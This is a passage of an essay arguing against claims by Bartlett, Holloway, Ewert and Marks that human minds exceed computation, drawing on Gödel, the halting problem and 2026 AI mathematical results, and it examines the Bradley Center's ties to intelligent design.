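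This proof covers every set only if induction applies to every property, and that is a second-order principle. Mathematicians can instead derive induction from well-ordering, but they have to assume one or the other. So Bartlett is asking computers to do without an assumption that people also make. Computers can prove well-ordering when induction is allowed. In the proof assistant Lean, induction comes with the definition of the natural numbers, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains well-ordering as a theorem.

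Bartlett might reply that people can see that induction is true, whereas someone had to give it to the computer. This reply has some merit. Feferman notes that the second-order axiom describes the natural numbers uniquely only if we read "every property" as covering arbitrary sets of numbers, and that no formal system can prove everything that follows from the axiom on that reading. If people grasp that reading directly, they might know more than any such system can prove.

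But people don't seem to get more answers this way. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all real numbers. Logicians can write a second-order sentence that is valid if and only if this hypothesis is true. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the hypothesis, and mathematicians still disagree about whether it has a definite truth value. If they have a grasp of infinity that goes beyond axioms, it hasn't helped them settle this question.

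### Mistaken axioms

People also adopt axioms that turn out to be wrong. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published a system from which he meant to derive arithmetic. One of its basic laws implied that every property determines a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly if it isn't, so Frege's system was inconsistent. Ernst Zermelo published more restrictive axioms in 1908, and the standard axioms of set theory developed from them.

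Frege's mistake means that a fair comparison must allow computers to be wrong as well, though it doesn't show that finding axioms is mechanical. Turing said in 1947 that a machine cannot be intelligent if we expect it to be infallible. A few years later, in a lecture that Copeland quotes, he called mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a human mathematician's power to find new methods.

The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that would work somewhat as Frege and his successors did, provisionally adding unproved statements to its axioms and dropping any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the denial of its Gödel sentence, which would leave it consistent but wrong. He also said that one could find a Gödel sentence for its whole procedure, as for any other set of rules.

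The first objection is good, but the second isn't quite right. Gödel's theorem applies to systems whose axioms a program can list without taking any back. Suppose a machine goes through the statements of arithmetic in order. It adopts each one, but switches to the denial if it finds a contradiction with PA and the statements it adopted earlier. If PA is consistent, the machine will eventually settle on an answer to each question in arithmetic. Some of its answers will be false, and it has no way to determine which are final. This isn't a good way to find the truth, but Frege and his readers couldn't tell that his axioms weren't final either.

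### Whether people have a fixed stock of axioms

Bartlett argues that science and mathematics would come to an end if people had only a fixed set of axioms, and that history suggests they won't. But mathematics could continue with a fixed set of axioms, because infinitely many theorems follow from it. Bartlett describes mathematical discoveries as discoveries of new axioms, but the standard axioms of set theory have stayed essentially the same since the 1920s, and most discoveries since then are theorems that follow from them.

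Even a historical record of constantly new axioms wouldn't support Bartlett's conclusion. The program that adds consistency statements never runs out of new axioms, although its rule never changes, so a mind could also produce new axioms forever by following a fixed program. The record would support Bartlett only if the new axioms formed a sequence that no program could produce. A finite record can't establish that, for the same reason that a finite list of halting verdicts can't.

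Turing suggested that learning could explain how people get past the limits of any one system. On Copeland's reading, a person's mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage, and to a different one after the person learns a new method of proof. Gödel's remarks to the logician Hao Wang contain the reply that if the overall plan of the mind's development is mechanical, one machine can do the work of the whole series of machines, and that machine has a Gödel sentence too. Copeland suggests that Turing might have located the non-mechanical part in randomness.

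Bartlett would probably say that a machine that learns takes in information from outside. But people do too, from teachers, books and the physical world. If he allows people, but not computers, to use outside information, the difference he finds between them comes from how he set up the comparison.

### What AI has discovered

Bartlett says that people discover truths about infinite matters and encode them for computers, which "cannot discover the truths by themselves". By the end of 2026, that description of mathematics was no longer tenable. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

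On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which looks for a counterexample among the whole numbers, never halts. So the proof also answers a halting question that people had failed to answer since 1859.

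Alpöge had a large part in this. He guided the search, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the results OpenAI had released in October. An OpenAI model produced 372 of those results, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). They are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a computer can discover by itself.

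Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and only 21% are counterexamples. So the model did not get its results mainly by searching for counterexamples, a task at which one might expect a fast machine to excel.

These results are still theorems. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof, 17 million lines of Lean code, depends directly only on Mathlib, so it follows from axioms that mathematicians had already accepted. Bartlett has always granted that computers are better than people at theorems, so he could say that his main claim survives. But he also counts the historical proofs of mathematics as discoveries of new axioms, and by that standard the AI proofs should count too. If the historical proofs don't count, he loses most of his historical evidence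 about people.

The invention of concepts, which lies between proving theorems and finding axioms, also matters here. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) says that the systems that solved open problems earlier in the year were not designed to formulate new theories, though some newer ones attempt it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described two of OpenAI's October solutions as "deeply creative". Both make inventive use of an existing concept, a construction that Sauer had already used in unexpected settings, and they apply it to two very different problems.

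Programs have produced concepts as well. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM started from about 100 concepts of set theory and 250 rules of thumb. *Generative Logic* (2025) recounts that AM defined the natural numbers and the primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. Lenat later acknowledged that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a short program often produced something mathematically meaningful. AM's results were also already known. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) starts from only logical axioms and one rule of inference. It builds its own library of useful theorems but doesn't add axioms.

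Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the Riemann proof on other grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. They may be right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but Bartlett's argument is about which truths a computer can reach. The Riemann result is still a truth he thought a computer couldn't reach alone, even if nobody understands it yet.

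Writing down a new axiom, in the strict sense of the word, is easy. Bartlett's own example of stepping outside a system is replacing Euclid's parallel axiom with its denial, and a program can do that and derive the consequences. But it is hard to judge which new axioms are consistent and worth having. None of the AI results described here is a new axiom that mathematicians have adopted, though very few mathematicians have produced one either.

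*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a possible experiment called MathZero, in which a system receives only the foundations of mathematics and has to rediscover the rest. To test Bartlett's claim, one could leave an axiom out of those foundations and see whether the system proposes it.

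## The Bradley Center and its ties to intelligent design

Mind Matters, which published Bartlett's essay on axioms and Holloway's articles on halting oracles, belongs to the Walter Bradley Center. The Center is a program of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that has promoted intelligent design since the 1990s. Several people who argue there that the mind is not computable also argue that evolution cannot explain life, and they sometimes use the same theorems for both claims.

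### The Center and the people around it

The Institute announced the Center in June 2018 in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), which asked whether people bear "evidence of purpose in our making" or are "meat-clad robots" that arose by chance through unguided evolution. The Center opened on 11 July. According to the Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center*, its mission is to explore AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that human beings have a special status. The page also states that computers cannot perform non-algorithmic operations and that human creativity has non-algorithmic aspects. The Center therefore starts from a conclusion that Bartlett argues for.

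The Bradley Center is named after the engineer Walter Bradley, who co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), an early influence on the intelligent design (ID) movement. William Dembski, the mathematician and philosopher who developed ID's main arguments from information theory, wrote the remarks *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation* for the Center's launch. In them, he credits *The Mystery of Life's Origin* with laying out information-theoretic barriers to life arising from random chemistry, and praises Bradley for standing against "the materialist currents of our age".

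The Discovery Institute is best known for its campaign against the standard account of evolution. In 2005 a US federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design (ID) is not science and that a Pennsylvania school district could not present it in biology classes. The Institute had opposed the district's policy, but it rejects the judge's view of ID.

Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, directs the Center. According to AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks*, he also edits *BIO-Complexity*, which Felsenstein's *Eric Holloway Needs Help Again* (2019) describes as an ID journal. Marks wrote a 2017 book on evolution and information with Dembski and Ewert. Holloway earned his doctorate under Marks. Ewert, another of Marks's former students, co-wrote the second edition of Dembski's *The Design Inference*.

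Bartlett is based at the Blyth Institute, a separate organisation. Much of the institute's work opposes methodological naturalism, the rule that science appeals only to natural causes. In 2016 it held a conference on alternatives to the rule, and Bartlett and Holloway edited the proceedings. They see the oracle model of the mind as an example of what researchers could study without the rule. But a super-Turing mind need not break the rule, since Penrose looks for his non-computable process in physics.

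### Holloway's argument from information

Dembski's term complex specified information (CSI) refers to a very improbable pattern that also fits a description one could give independently of it. A page of meaningful English would qualify, unlike a page of random letters. In *An Artificial Controversy*, Holloway treats CSI as a refined form of mutual information, a standard measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another.

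One version of this measure uses programs. Let K(X) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string X. The mutual information of X and Y is roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(X:Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y).

A record of 1,000 coin tosses shares about 1,000 bits with an exact copy of itself, but almost none with the record of a separate series of tosses. The number of shared bits is called mutual information. Levin proved that processing a string X with a program E can raise its mutual information with another string Y by at most about K(E), the length of E's shortest description. Random changes can raise it too, but the chance of gaining *m* bits that way is about 1 in 2^*m*.

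Holloway's argument then runs as follows:

1. Intelligence creates CSI from scratch, and nothing else does.
2. CSI is a kind of mutual information.
3. By Levin's theorem, no combination of computation and chance creates mutual information.
4. A halting oracle can do what computation and chance cannot.
5. So intelligence is a halting oracle.

In *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Swamidass objected to the first step, saying there was "zero evidence" that intelligence creates CSI in Levin's sense, and that nobody could design a test because nobody can measure the quantity. No program can compute K for every string. Holloway answered that he was arguing by definition, since he defines intelligence as whatever can create CSI from scratch. That definition makes the first step true but leaves open whether humans have this kind of intelligence. Novelists and engineers certainly produce improbable,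 meaningful patterns, but to show that they create the information from scratch, one would have to rule out that it came from their upbringing, reading and observations of the world.

The fourth step also has a problem, because a halting oracle adds information only about halting and whatever depends on it. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and locks the results in a drawer, a halting oracle can't reveal them. So even if people did create information about all sorts of things, being halting oracles wouldn't explain how.

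Holloway applies the third step to evolution as well. In *The EricMH Information Argument and Simulation*, he lets X be the starting material, Y the organism to be explained and E the evolutionary process, and writes

I(E,X:Y) ≤ I(X:Y) + I(E:Y).

He concludes that if neither X nor E has any information about Y, the two together have none. That isn't true in general. Let X and E be two independent strings of random bits, and let Y have a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Neither string alone reveals anything about Y, but together they determine it. Levin's theorem allows for this because a random string E has a long description, so K(E) is large.

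A process with a long description can add a lot of information, and an environment has a very long description. In a cold climate, animals with thicker fur leave more young, and after many generations the genes for fur reflect the climate. That information came from the climate, because the cold killed more of the animals with thinner fur. Holloway replies to such cases that if E already has information about Y, one must explain where E got it. But when Y is a feature of the environment and the environment does the selecting, that information needs no further source.

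Participants in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, a 2018 thread on the Peaceful Science forum, also argued that DNA is only a small part of a system that includes the organism, the planet and the sun, so a limit on the whole system's information doesn't stop the information in DNA from increasing. Another post gave everyday examples of mutual information from natural processes, such as the similar temperatures on neighbouring city blocks. Holloway eventually accepted that evolution might increase calculable approximations of mutual information, and that these might be the only measure that matters. He still held that evolution could not increase the exact quantity.

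In *Eric Holloway needs our help* (2018), the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein lists published objections to Dembski's law that natural processes cannot create CSI. He points out that Dembski's proof changes the specification from one generation to the next, but it would have to keep the specification the same to show that evolution cannot make a population fitter. Felsenstein adds that since 2005 Dembski has counted a pattern as CSI only if natural processes could not have produced it. Under that definition, one has to show that evolution can't explain a pattern before calling it CSI, so the label adds nothing to the argument.

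Dembski used related results against AI at the launch. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that no algorithm can be a universal problem solver, and added, "Yet what algorithms can't do, humans can." But the proof covers any way of choosing where to look next, including a person's or even an oracle's. People do well because the problems they meet have patterns, and programs can use those patterns too.

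### Ewert's argument from algorithms

Ewert accepts that human problem-solving is algorithmic and argues that evolution could not have produced the algorithm. He explains his reasoning in an interview that the Institute's ID podcast repeated in August, ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026):

1. Solving any kind of problem amounts to settling some set of halting questions, so a mind is a partial halting detector.
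2. To build a reliable detector, one has to know that it is correct.
3. Whether a detector is correct is itself a halting question, because a program could go through its verdicts and stop at the first mistake.
4. No detector can settle this question for itself or for a more powerful detector, or it would run into the contradiction in Turing's proof.
5. So an algorithm can build only detectors weaker than itself.

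In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in *Minding the Brain*, Ewert concludes that AI will never match human ability, that no AI will build a smarter successor, and that the human mind must come from something more powerful than itself. He thinks a chain of ever more powerful algorithms can't go back forever, so it must begin with an intelligence that is not an algorithm.

The fourth step claims more than Turing proved. He showed that every reliable detector fails to settle *some* program, but not that the program checking a stronger detector is one of them. Gödel's second theorem supports Ewert better, since a consistent formal system cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system that contains it. If minds worked like such systems, they could not prove a superior mind reliable.

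But the second step fails, because one can build something without proving that it is reliable. A short program that writes out every possible program in turn will eventually write out detectors far better than its author, although it can't identify them and a blind search would take far too long to be useful. Evolution's search is not blind, because chance supplies small variations on what already works and the environment removes many of the failures. An animal that wrongly predicts that a flood will never reach its den may die, even though nobody has analysed its reasoning. What survives has passed many tests but may still be wrong about cases that never came up. People can be wrong in the same way, as Frege's axioms showed.

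Ewert replies from his own research on computer simulations of evolution, in which he found that the programmers had built in help. In Richard Dawkins's example, random letters evolve into a line from *Hamlet* because the program compares every attempt with that line. Ewert is right that the program was given its target, but in nature the environment selects among variants without containing a description of the finished animal. Dembski and Marks argued in 2009 that the pattern of fitness that makes evolution succeed must itself come from design. Felsenstein notes that, with this argument, they no longer deny that natural selection can produce adaptations.

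It is harder to explain why selection for survival produced people who can prove theorems about infinite sets. General reasoning, language and teaching may explain much of this ability, but biologists don't have a full explanation. The halting problem doesn't help answer the question, because it doesn't limit what selection can build by trial and error.

Ewert predicts from his argument that AI will keep approaching human ability without exceeding it, and he agrees that runaway growth in machine intelligence would refute him. That hasn't happened, but AI systems have now solved problems that their makers and other mathematicians could not. He could answer that people with unlimited time would have solved them too. His prediction would then be about ideal people, and no comparison with actual people could refute it.

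In Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer*, Marks and Holloway argue that people can understand truths that no algorithmic system can prove. Holloway holds that natural processes can't have made the mind because it is beyond computation. Ewert thinks the mind is a computation, but one too sophisticated for evolution to have produced. Ewert's interviewer remarked that Ewert and his colleagues end up in much the same position. The Center therefore doesn't require its writers to agree with Bartlett about the mind. Refuting Bartlett also wouldn't remove the case for design, since Ewert's version already assumes that the mind is computable.

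### Marks and *Non-Computable You*

In *Non-Computable You*, Marks (2022) makes a much broader claim than Bartlett, arguing that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding because these are non-computable. He explains the halting problem at length and uses "halting oracle" to mean a computer program that would solve it. He is correct that no halting oracle in this sense can exist, but this doesn't refute Bartlett's model, because Bartlett's oracle is not a program.

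Marks's first example is biting into a lemon. He argues that because one can't convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell, one can't write software that would give a computer the experience. In a magazine article quoted in Mind Matters (2023), he writes, "If the true experience can't be explained, it is nonalgorithmic and therefore non-computable."

The halting problem is non-computable because no program can answer every case correctly, but the taste of a lemon isn't a problem with answers. The example of the man without taste shows that a description can't replace an experience, which has nothing to do with Turing's theorem. A perfect simulation of a stomach doesn't digest food either, but that doesn't mean stomachs can compute more than a Turing machine can.

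Marks's best reply is that he means duplicating an experience, not describing it, and that no program could be in pain because programs only manipulate symbols. Philosophers with no connection to ID have defended similar views. He can add that the halting problem proves some things are beyond computers, so nobody can assume that the mind isn't one of them. Both points are reasonable, but the second leaves open whether the mind is computable. The first is an argument about consciousness, which Bartlett leaves out of his case, and it would be just as strong if computers could solve the halting problem.

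Marks's argument about understanding relies on John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols he can't read. If the story works, the man gives good answers without understanding them. The story therefore gives no reason to think that some questions can be answered only by someone with understanding, which is the sort of difference Bartlett's argument needs.

Marks has called creativity the "most testable" of the non-computable abilities, according to Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* (2022). He uses the Lovelace test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, which counts a program as creative if it does something that neither its programmer nor another expert can explain. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made a move that astonished experts. Marks says this doesn't count, because AlphaGo was trained to play Go and did so. He writes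 that it would have passed if it had beaten every opponent at Parcheesi, a task it wasn't programmed for.

General-purpose AI models now do many things that nobody programmed individually, so some of them may pass by that standard. Marks could say that developers trained them to be general. But he has also argued that a concept is, by definition, no longer creative once it is reduced to a formula a computer can use. If so, no result from a computer could count as creative, and creativity isn't testable after all.

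The book also lists the Riemann hypothesis among the open problems that a halting oracle could settle. Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof in November 2026 without such an oracle. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from helping to settle a particular case.

### Egnor and Shallit on meaning

Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who writes for Mind Matters, claimed that every thought is about something, while computation has no meaning in itself. Jeffrey Shallit, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo and a long-standing critic of Dembski, called this "a classic blunder". He asked who could deny that the answer has meaning when a program adds up 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and returns π²/6. He also asked why short-term weather forecasts are so accurate if the computations behind them mean nothing.

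In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn’t know how computers work*, Egnor replied that all the meaning in a computer comes from people. He argued that programmers decide what the patterns of electrons stand for and users read them that way, just as readers find meaning in a printed copy of *Hamlet* although the ink understands nothing. Stones that a storm happened to arrange as "SOS", on his view, would not be a call for help.

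The forecasts show that a computation can track the world closely, and that its success doesn't depend only on how someone interprets it. They don't show that the computer understands rain, and Egnor denies that it does. However, he doesn't explain why patterns in a brain can be about something in their own right when patterns in a computer can't. He would say that a mind makes the difference, but whether a machine could have a mind is the point in dispute.

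Neither position settles Bartlett's question. Even if Egnor is right, a machine that understands nothing might still solve every problem that people can solve.

### Motive and argument

The link with ID helps explain where these arguments have appeared. The Discovery Institute's press published *Non-Computable You* and *Minding the Brain*, and the Blyth Institute's press published Bartlett's chapter on oracles. At both presses, people who share the authors' aims decide what to print, so readers can be less sure that a hostile expert has checked the work. This may also be one reason so few critics have answered Bartlett.

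There are exceptions. Bartlett's 2023 article appeared in a philosophy journal, and Marks (2026) lists a 2022 paper on artificial general intelligence, written with Dembski and Samuel Haug, in an IEEE engineering journal. Outside experts have also reviewed Dembski's work in print. For instance, Devine's *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, argues that Dembski's procedure for detecting design is flawed because it eliminates natural explanations before chance. Felsenstein complains that Holloway keeps saying he can find no sound objection to Dembski when many have been in print for years.

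The Center's connection to intelligent design is also evidence of motive. Its founders wanted to oppose materialism, and its mission statement describes human exceptionalism as a truth. Such an institution is likely to publish arguments for that view much more readily than arguments against it, so the number of supporting articles on Mind Matters is little indication of how strong the case is.

The Bradley Center's ties to intelligent design don't make its arguments false. Levin's theorem is sound regardless of who cites it, and Holloway's use of it fails at particular steps that anyone can check. If Bartlett could show that people settle a set of halting questions that no program can, his employer and his religion would be irrelevant. Some critics would be glad to see any argument against materialism fail, but that doesn't make their objections wrong either.

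Few named critics have objected to the Center's work on the mind because of its ties to intelligent design. Felsenstein calls Mind Matters an "anti-artificial-intelligence blog" of the Discovery Institute, but his objections are to the mathematics. The first post in *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, apparently by Swamidass, criticises the Institute for beating an "anti-evolution drum" for 25 years. The writer still hoped that AI would be a fresh start, and thought the Institute might have something useful to say about technology and values.

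The Center doesn't seem to have published a direct answer to the charge. Dembski came closest at the launch, when he predicted controversy and blamed a "materialist science culture" that expects everyone to believe the mind is a computation. He also said that the arguments against this view varied in merit and that the Center should air the best of them. In *Eric Holloway*, Holloway partly blamed ID's lack of practical applications on the persecution of ID researchers in universities, but he also thought the movement had spent too much effort on polemics and not enough on science.
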